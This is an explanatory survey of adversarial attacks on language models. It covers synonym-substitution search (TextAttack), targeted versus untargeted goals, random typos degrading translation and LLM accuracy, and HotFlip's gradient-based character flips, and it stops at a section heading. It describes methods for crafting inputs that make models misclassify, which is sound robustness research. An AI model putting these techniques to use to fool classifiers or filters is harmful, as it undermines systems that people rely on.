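# Attacks on language models by synonym substitution and typos, and the limits of untargeted attacks

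## What an attack on text is, and what makes it targeted or untargeted

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The perturbation is the edit or edits that turn the original into the altered version. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library of such attacks, gives an example in which the perturbation is a single word. The model under attack is a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, and it runs on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes it rate the sentence negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%, though a human reader would still take the sentence as praise.

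Researchers have attacked models that sort reviews, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, translation systems, and models that read program code. The idea came from image recognition, and much of what is distinctive about attacks on text comes from the difficulty of adapting it.

### Noise on pixels

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely visible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Theorists still study this effect in image networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

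A quick recipe for producing such images came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training gives a network a cost function $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network with weights $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient of that cost with respect to the image is a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry tells how fast the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

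$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

In their best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an image that stores 8 bits per pixel. The eye can't see the change, but the network's answer is different. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to many small changes adding up. For a single unit that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results, the attack changes every value in the direction that pushes the sum the same way. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or roughly 10.5.

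The recipe requires that the input can be changed by a tiny amount and that the change goes unnoticed, but text meets neither requirement.

### Why the recipe fails on text

A text model receives a word as an entry number in its vocabulary. Suppose "perfect" is entry 4,071. The model uses that number to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, and does all further calculation on the embedding. An attacker can't change the entry number slightly, because there is no entry 4,071.3. The attacker could round fractional inputs to the nearest whole number, but then the output would be constant between jumps, so its derivative with respect to the entry number would be zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A zero derivative can't be used to decide which way to change the number. Even a nonzero derivative would mean little, because the numbering is arbitrary and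 entry 4,072 might be "tractor".

Because embeddings are continuous, an attacker can compute the gradient there and nudge the embedding instead of the word. But the nudged embedding may not correspond to any word, as the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out. The attacker can replace it with the nearest embedding that does, but if the nudge is small, this is usually the word they started from. If the nudge is large, the nearest word may lie some way off in another direction, where the gradient no longer predicts the loss well. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) identifies the same weakness in later attacks that search a continuous space and then convert every word back at once. The loss these attacks reached in the continuous space differs considerably from the loss on the actual text.

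Gradients can still be useful for attacking text. HotFlip, an attack from 2017, computes them with respect to one-hot vectors (lists of zeros with a single 1 marking which character or word is present) and uses them to rank whole swaps of one character or word for another. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) reports a gradient-based search that cut a model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. People eventually found ways around the discreteness of text, but it explains why so many early attacks relied more on trial and error than on gradients.

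The second difficulty is that a reader can see the edits. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that two strings of text are indistinguishable only if they are identical. (NLP is natural language processing.) One attack in TextAttack's catalogue gets around this by inserting characters that the computer stores but the screen doesn't show, or by swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. Most attacks instead try to make the altered text look nearly the same, using typos and single-character changes, or mean the same, using synonyms and paraphrases. A known weakness of typos is that a spellchecker may correct them before the model receives the text.

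It is harder to preserve meaning when editing text than when editing an image. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal, whereas deleting one negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. If an edit removes "not" from "not worth seeing", the correct label changes too, so a model that changes its answer is right and the edited text is not an adversarial example. Image researchers could limit the size of the noise and assume that the label stayed the same, but no such limit works for text. Automatic checks are used instead, but they are not yet close to human judgement, according to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021).

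### What the attacker can see

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which the attacker can read in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs, each of which is called a query, and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "white-box" more narrowly, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and puts the many cases of partial knowledge under "gray-box".

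The same taxonomy divides black-box attacks by what the model returns for each query. A score-based attacker receives the model's confidence in each answer, while a decision-based attacker receives only the final label. If an edit lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 70%, a score-based attacker can see the progress and build on it, but a decision-based attacker can't distinguish that edit from one that had no effect.

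### The four parts of an attack

Once an attacker gives up on sliding smoothly downhill, what remains is a search through altered texts. Morris and colleagues describe any such search by four components, and the description has held up well enough that later surveys adopted it:

- The goal function decides whether the model's output counts as a success, and scores how close a failed attempt came.
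- The transformation proposes edits. It might list the synonyms of each word, or every way of swapping two neighbouring letters.
- The constraints throw out proposals that stray too far. Typical ones demand that a replacement be the same part of speech, or that no more than a fifth of the words change.
- The search method chooses which of the surviving candidates to try on the model, and which to build on next.

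In the "spotless" example, the goal is to make the model give any label other than positive. The transformation replaces words with near neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms close together, and the constraints compare parts of speech and sentence meaning. The search replaces words one at a time, starting with those that most affect the model's answer.

It needs some such shortcut because the number of candidates is enormous. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, every position offers $T + 1$ choices (the substitutes, plus leaving the word alone). Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of altered texts as

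$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

where the subtraction removes the original. Three words with two synonyms each give 26 altered versions, which anyone could write out by hand. Twenty words with five synonyms each give $6^{20} - 1$, about 3.7 million billion. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take some 116,000 years. And twenty words is a short text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the versions that their substitution rules allowed for film reviews from the IMDB website, and found a median of $10^{31}$ per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

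A greedy search needs far fewer queries. It tries every single-word substitution, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats on the words it has not yet changed. For the twenty-word text, that takes at most 100 queries in the first round, 95 in the second, and so on down to 5, for a total of at most 1,050. However, the search can fail even when an adversarial example exists, because it can miss a pair of substitutions that do little separately but succeed together.

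The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly answered inputs for which the search finds an adversarial example. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, a model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack, so those don't count. Of the other 157, a typo-based attack fooled the model on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful attack has been applied. Here the model still classified 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, or 14.5%.

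These numbers depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same BERT model on Yelp reviews, and varied only the source of synonyms and the constraints that filtered them. The success rate was 39.5% with the first set of rules, 63.2% with the second and 93.2% with the third. The choice of search method mattered less. With the second set, a search that evolves a swarm of candidates raised the rate to 74.9%, but needed about twenty times as many queries. A paper that introduces a new search and loosens the constraints at the same time therefore shows very little about the search, and Yoo and colleagues complain that many papers did this.

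### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

The goal function is where targeted and untargeted attacks part ways. Write $f(x)$ for the label the model gives to input $x$, and $y$ for the correct label, with $f(x) = y$ before the attack. An untargeted attack looks for an altered input $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y$$

A targeted attack fixes a wrong label $t$ in advance and looks for an $x'$ such that

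$$f(x') = t, \quad t \neq y$$

In both cases $x'$ must satisfy the constraints, and $y$ must still be its correct label.

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. If the labels are positive and negative and the correct one is positive, the only wrong answer is negative. With three or more classes, a targeted success is still always an untargeted one, because the target $t$ differs from the correct label $y$. But an untargeted success may miss a given target, because any of the $K - 1$ wrong classes counts, where $K$ is the number of classes. So for a search that always finds a successful edit when one exists, the untargeted success rate is an upper bound on the success rate for any single target. It gives no lower bound, because an attacker might always be able to change a model's answer from "World" to "Business" but never to "Sports".

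Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, called untargeted attacks on images strictly less powerful than targeted ones and left them out of their paper. They described an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack at every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original. They reported results for the easiest target, the hardest target and one picked at random, which is much more informative than a single untargeted figure. For images, switching between untargeted and targeted attacks hardly changes the method. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the gradient-sign formula. The untargeted version adds noise to raise the loss for the correct label, and the targeted version subtracts noise to lower the loss for label $t$.

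Targeted and untargeted searches over words differ in how they rank candidates. Let $F_k(x')$ be the probability the model gives to label $k$. An untargeted search ranks candidates by $1 - F_y(x')$, the total probability of all the incorrect labels. A targeted search can rank them by $F_t(x')$, the probability of the target label. The best edit can differ between the two rankings. In an invented example, a news classifier with three classes reads an article whose correct label is World, and the attacker has two synonyms to choose from.

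| | World | Business | Sci/Tech | Untargeted score | Score for target Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Synonym A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Synonym B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The untargeted search picks A, which has the higher score. Business now leads with 0.45, so the label is wrong and the attack ends after one edit. A search targeting Sci/Tech picks B, because A lowers the probability of Sci/Tech. After B, World still leads Sci/Tech by 0.45 to 0.35, so the targeted search has to find another edit. But B has narrowed the gap between Sci/Tech and the leading class from 0.30 to 0.10, whereas A would have left it at 0.30, with Business leading instead of World. In Roth and colleagues' geometric description, an untargeted attack moves toward the nearest boundary between the model's classes, while a targeted attack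 moves toward a particular boundary, which may be further away.

An attacker who sees only labels can't detect the progress from 0.20 to 0.35, because the model still returns "World" with synonym B, as it did for the original text.

The definitions need adjusting for systems that output text rather than a label, because almost any edit to a sentence changes something in its translation, which makes $f(x') \neq y$ too easy to satisfy. The goal of an untargeted attack on translation is instead to make the output as bad as possible by some measure, often BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference from 0 to 100. The goal of a targeted attack is to make specific content appear in the output. Roth and colleagues cite an attack meant to insert "22°C" into the German translation of a plea for help in heat of over 100°F. It succeeded by changing the 100 to 102, an edit that a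 strict constraint on meaning would have ruled out.

Most attacks on text have been untargeted. Of the 16 that Morris and colleagues reimplemented, 12 aim only to cause a misclassification of any kind, and one, DeepWordBug, has both targeted and untargeted versions. The other three have different goals, such as damaging a translation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* suggests that targeted attacks are harder to generate because they typically require knowledge of the model's parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the targeted score in the table uses only the probabilities that a score-based attacker already receives, and DeepWordBug is a black-box attack. The choice of test data probably played a part too. Researchers commonly tested attacks on film and restaurant reviews with two labels, where the targeted and untargeted goals are the same because there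 is only one wrong label.

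## Random typing errors, from machine translation to large language models

The crudest way to perturb a text is to misspell words at random, without searching for the most damaging errors. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) measured how much such misspellings worsened the output of three systems that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English.

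The three systems handled spelling differently. char2char reads and writes single characters. Nematus works with subwords, splitting longer words into frequent fragments. charCNN treats words as units but computes each word's embedding from its letters, using filters that cover six letters at a time. Access to letters helps a translation system with rare words and inflected forms, so one might have expected it to help with misspellings too.

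Belinkov and Bisk generated four kinds of synthetic noise, shown here on the word "noise":

- A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters, but never the first or last ("nosie").
- A middle scramble shuffles everything between the first and last letters ("nisoe").
- A full scramble shuffles the whole word ("iones").
- A key error replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

The noise applies to every word, except that swaps and middle scrambles skip words of fewer than four letters. For comparison, Belinkov and Bisk also collected errors made by people. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German from Wikipedia and language learners' writing, and the Czech from essays by non-native speakers. A program then replaced every word that had a misspelling in the collection, which was about 40% of the words in the French and German test texts and 51% in the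 Czech.

| BLEU | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Key error | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

A German speaker had no trouble translating a passage whose words had their middle letters scrambled. The translation system Nematus left most of the words in scrambled German, and another system, char2char, wrote that Cambridge was one of the most important features of Cambridge.

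These error rates are unrealistically high, since nobody hits a wrong key in every word. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) tested smaller amounts of natural error on a newer system. Errors in 2.4% of German words lowered BLEU from 34.20 to 32.73, and errors in 9.7% of words lowered it to 27.93.

### Spell-checking and training on noise

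Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether a spellchecker could restore translation quality. They ran texts with natural errors through Google Translate before and after correcting them with Google's spellchecker, always accepting its first suggestion. In French, the errors cut BLEU from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it only to 21.4. German recovered somewhat better, falling from 38.7 to 18.6 and rising to 25.0 after correction. In Czech, the errors cut BLEU from 26.5 to 12.3, and correction lowered it slightly further, to 11.2. The spellchecker often offered a long list of Czech word forms, and the first was unlikely to be the right one.

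The other remedy they tried was to put the noise into the training data. These are the French results for charCNN:

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Key error | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Key errors | 38.49 | 10.56 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
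| Full scrambles, key errors and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of noise nearly removes the damage from that kind but does little or nothing against the others, except that training on full scrambles also protects against swaps, which are a mild case of scrambling. Only models trained on natural errors could handle them. This result slightly overstates their robustness, because the training and test errors came from the same collection and some misspellings appeared in both.

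A system that ignores letter order does no better overall. Belinkov and Bisk built one that averages the embeddings of a word's letters, so "noise" and "iones" get the same representation. It scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but 4.27 with key errors.

Synthetic noise prepared the models badly for real mistakes, which may be partly because none of the four generators drops a letter. Belinkov and Bisk looked through about 40 of the German errors and found that roughly a third were missing letters. Another third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem".

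Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the training words clean and divided the rest equally among deletions, insertions, random substitutions and swaps. When they misspelled every German word for which they had a natural error, their system scored 23.34 BLEU, against 12.49 for the same system trained on clean text. On error-free German it lost only 0.67 points. Without deletions in the training noise, the score on natural errors fell to 14.96, whereas dropping swaps hardly changed it (23.07). So random noise can prepare a model for real typos, provided it includes the right operations. It hardly helped with Reddit posts, where the score for French into English moved from 23.6 to 24.1. Informal writing departs from standard text more through slang, new words and abbreviations like "catho" for "catholique" than through typos.

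### What a typo does to the tokens

Most large language models take subwords as input, as Nematus did. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own embedding. A common word usually has its own token. Suppose "explains" is one token. The misspelling "expkains" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". The model then receives three embeddings, none of which is the embedding of "explains". A one-letter typo can therefore greatly change the embeddings the model receives.

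*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Typing errors lengthened one problem from 48 tokens to 63, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the question.

Large models cope well with split words, so the splitting itself does not seem to explain the harm from typos. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models correctly spelled GSM8K problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Only the smallest models did badly (Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%).

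In their main experiment, which was far harsher, they inserted an invisible character after every visible one to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. This turns the word "the" into six tokens, half of them for invisible characters. Qwen3-30B with its reasoning mode on dropped from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each letter, and to 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner dropped less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three.

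One variant shows how much depends on the tokenizer. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" instead of the invisible character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As after each letter. The tokenizer had merged many of the As with neighbouring letters into single tokens, so the model no longer received the original letters separately. Forcing one token per character removed the anomaly. Zhu and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, suggesting that the harm comes from fragments that were rare in the model's training data. On GSM8K, letter confusions typical of scanned documents broke words into more pieces than swaps did, yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 91% with them, against 79% with swaps and 95% on clean text.

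### How current models do

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of ordinary typos. Its generator, MulTypo, imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, favours the later letters of a word, and then replaces, inserts or deletes a letter or transposes two. Replacements come from neighbouring keys. Only letters typed by different hands are transposed, because such slips usually happen that way. MulTypo skips numbers, whether written as digits or words. English-speaking judges found an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 from a generator that did not take keyboard layout into account.

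Zhao and colleagues ran 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on five tasks, with typos in 10%, 40% and 70% of words. At the 10% rate, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their clean score. The loss fell from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% in the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in OLMo, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and those in between lost more. Typos did the least harm when models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and maths problems were among the tasks harmed most. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models scored slightly higher on English text with typos than on clean English text, but they lost 11.9% in Russian, and the Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali.

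Realistic typos also reduce a model's accuracy less than arbitrary ones. With errors in 70% of words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of maths problems under MulTypo and 12.0% under the generator that ignored keyboard layout. A result for "typos at 70%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenter generated the typos.

Zhu and colleagues tested stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2026, with and without reasoning before answering. They altered one letter in 10% of the words in four benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). Average accuracy was as follows:

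| | Clean | Key errors | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" to the open models' prompts did almost nothing, so the problem isn't just untidy input.

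The second row is surprising. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, because early misreadings spread through more steps. Their evidence is fairly weak. They tested the OpenAI models on only 100 questions from each benchmark, so each average is uncertain by about two points either way. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored higher with swaps than on clean text. Other results suggest that reasoning helps. It raised Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 57.5% in the test with one invisible character per letter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under word-level edits, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

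A second problem with the maths scores is that Zhu and colleagues let errors fall on numerals. Under swaps, a GSM8K answer that had been right turned wrong 77% of the time when the error hit a numeral, and 33% of the time otherwise. But a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the correct answer, just as deleting a "not" can, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. This can't explain the losses on the other three benchmarks, where numbers matter much less, but it probably inflates the losses on GSM8K.

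Romanou and colleagues were more careful. They kept typos out of equations and had a language model check 2,400 altered questions; it judged that five had lost information needed for the answer. Their default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, yet Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also report the worst result from a wider set of word-level edits, including typos, extra spaces, split and merged words, and deleted function words. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Six open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the commercial models had no clear advantage. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and these figures may not apply to them.

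The effect of typos also depends on the benchmark. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU falls steadily as typos become more frequent, but finds no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Compression does not seem to make models more sensitive to such errors. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) found that storing a Llama 3 model's weights in 4 bits each made it no worse under 15 kinds of character and word edits.

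### How the error spreads through the layers

Each layer of a language model updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and these weights are called attention. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to misspelled fragments. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share peaked in the middle layers (11 to 15 out of 32) and again in the last three. With swaps in 30% of words, it averaged 17% in that model and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B.

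They concluded that this diversion of attention, their first explanation for the lost accuracy, couldn't be the only cause, because GSM8K showed less diversion than BoolQ and lost far more accuracy. So they ran each GSM8K problem twice, clean and misspelled, and copied parts of the clean run into the misspelled one. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring only the clean attention lowered accuracy further, by 41% of the gap between clean and misspelled text. Restoring only the clean embeddings closed 56% of the gap, and restoring both closed 71%. Mistral and Gemma models also did worse with only the attention restored and recovered about half the gap with both. Attending to the right word doesn't help if its embedding is garbled. With 100 problems per model, the margins of error are wide (41% to 103% for the 71% figure), but the direction is plausible.

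Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared whole layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on clean and altered text. Of the six kinds of edit they tried, random characters and key errors produced the least similar activations, while shuffling a stretch of tokens left them much more similar. They point out that this difference is partly an artefact. A typo adds tokens and shifts everything after it, so the comparison pairs tokens that don't correspond. The edit rates aren't comparable either, because some apply to characters and others to words. If each character has a 5% chance of an error, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one.

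Some parts of a model may specialise in handling typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for them among attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. It scores each head by how much its behaviour changes on misspelled text, and distinguishes heads that concentrate on a few tokens from heads that spread their attention over the context. Zhuo and colleagues also saw some heads attend mostly to the real characters rather than the inserted ones.

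### Correcting the input

Spell-checking still works poorly as a defense. Zhu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions per test. After key errors, it recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K. After swaps, it lowered accuracy on both, because the checker often replaced a garbled word with a valid but wrong one, which changes the meaning and is harder to recognize as an error.

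Having the model repair its own prompt was even riskier. This recovered half the accuracy lost to key errors on GSM8K, but on BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote the passage that the questions were about. Using a larger model as the editor fixed the problem on BoolQ after key errors but changed nothing in the other three tests.

Yet Zhuo and colleagues got a large gain from a similar idea. When they showed Qwen3-30B one worked example of cleaning up the text before solving the problem, its accuracy with one invisible character per letter rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. This probably worked because the inserted characters leave every original letter intact and in order. A key error destroys the original character, and if that was a digit, a dictionary can't recover it.

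### Why random noise has no target

In the four-part description of an attack, a typo generator has a transformation and some constraints, but no goal function or search method. It edits the text without using the model's output or a wrong label $t$. Strictly speaking, it isn't even an untargeted attack, because it doesn't select edits that cause errors. When the model fails, the wrong answer can be anything, such as a number copied from the question or a remark about Cambridge.

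What such a test measures is an average. Write $D(x)$ for the random misspellings of an input $x$ that the generator can produce. The test estimates

$$\Pr_{x' \sim D(x)}[f(x') \neq y]$$

and averages it over many inputs. For people who type carelessly and want a useful reply, that is the right quantity. An attacker needs only one $x'$ that works. Suppose a model answers 98% of the misspelled versions of a question correctly, and an attacker can generate versions at random and check each reply. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Checking the replies turns the noise into a search, though a very wasteful one.

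Every failure on random noise is therefore a real adversarial example, as long as the correct answer hasn't changed. The failure rate is a lower limit on the success rate of an attacker allowed the same edits, but it doesn't give an upper limit. Chan and colleagues measured part of the difference between random and targeted edits by replacing tokens at the same positions, once at random and once with tokens chosen by HotFlip, the gradient-based attack. They scored each model by the average negative log of the probability it gave to each next token, so higher is worse. GPT-2 scored 3.92 on clean text. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, it scored 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with HotFlip's, so the typical probability was about 12 times lower with HotFlip's. All six models they tested did worse with HotFlip's replacements than with random ones.

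Training a model on one kind of noise may not protect it against another. Belinkov and Bisk's French model trained on swaps scored 4.85 on key errors, in which a letter is replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, while the model trained without noise scored 8.26. An attacker who knew about the training could therefore use key errors instead of swaps.

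## HotFlip: choosing the worst character edit with gradients

An attacker who can read a model's weights can estimate which typos are likely to work instead of trying them at random. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible one-letter change at once. The attack is untargeted, so it looks for the change that most increases the model's loss on the correct label.

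### Getting a gradient from a letter

The model in this attack takes text as input one character at a time. Suppose the alphabet has four letters, a, d, o and t. The letter "o" is then represented by the one-hot vector (0, 0, 1, 0). The model multiplies this vector by a table of embeddings, which picks out the row for "o". The multiplication also works for (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is half "a" and half "o", although no text corresponds to it. The loss $J$ is therefore defined for mixtures of letters as well as single letters, and it has a usable gradient.

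At each position in the text, the gradient has one entry per letter of the alphabet. Changing the letter $a$ to $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ in the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. If the loss kept changing at its current rate all the way, the total change would be

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every replacement letter, and takes the largest. In an invented example, the text is "dot" and the gradient is as follows:

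| Position | a | d | o | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now "d") | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 (now "o") | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 (now "t") | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Replacing "o" with "a" scores 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, the highest of the nine possible flips, so HotFlip changes "dot" to "dat". The entry for "a" is larger in the third position, but the "t" it would replace there has an entry of 0.7, so that flip would lower the estimated loss by 0.1.

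Computing the whole table takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Measuring the effect of each flip directly would take nine forward passes here, and 13,800 for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70.

### Insertions, deletions and longer attacks

An insertion pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a run of flips. Inserting "a" after the "d" turns "dot" into "daot". The second letter changes from "o" to "a", the third from "t" to "o", and the fourth from empty padding to "t". The first two flips score 0.9 and −0.4. If the third scores 0.4, the three add up to 0.9, the same as the single flip to "dat". But several flips change the input more than one does, so HotFlip divides the total by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips. The insertion then scores 0.37 and the single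 flip 0.64. A deletion works the same way, with the letters moving left.

One edit is often not enough, and each edit changes the gradient. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient on the altered text before choosing the next edit. It uses a beam search, which at each step keeps the $b$ altered texts with the largest total estimated gain so far. A search of $r$ steps needs about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every flip would need about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For the 200-character text, with a beam of 10 and eight steps, HotFlip needs about 80 passes of each kind, while trying every flip would need about 1.1 million forward passes.

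### The test on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The classifier builds an embedding for each word from its letters and then reads the words in order. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, with a beam of 10. Edits that produced another word in the vocabulary were off limits, because they were more likely to change the meaning. (This also means that a spellchecker could flag nearly every edit.)

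Changing one letter was sometimes enough to make the classifier mislabel an article, though the method does not control which wrong label results. The classifier labelled an article about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, as World with 57% confidence. When "mood" in the phrase "a mood of optimism" was changed to "mooP", the label became Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. In another World article, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the label to Business with 94% confidence.

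Over the full test set, flips alone succeeded on 98.16% of articles. A separate run on a tenth of the test set also allowed insertions and deletions. In that run, the attacker had to change 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text, to get a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence. More than 90% of the attacks still succeeded when the wrong answer needed 90% confidence. Random letter changes, checked by querying the classifier, did much worse.

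Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify 600 articles, half of them altered. The workers were nearly as accurate on the altered articles (median 85.71%) as on the clean ones (median 87.49%).

### Why one letter moves a word so far

A model with a fixed list of words gives every misspelling the same "unknown" embedding. A character-based model computes a separate embedding for any string of letters, and a misspelling's embedding can be closer to another word's than to the original's. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in their classifier were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest. "Lowered" without its first letter was near "powered" and "empowered". The classifier's filters cover six letters at a time, so a single change to a short word affects almost all of their outputs.

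In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked sentiment classifiers by trying every permitted one-character edit of a film review until one worked. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a classifier with whole-word embeddings, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-only one, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which uses subwords. The attacker has more to choose from with BERT because each misspelling of "beautiful" is a different input, whereas the whole-word model receives "unknown" for nearly all of them.

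### Whole words instead of letters

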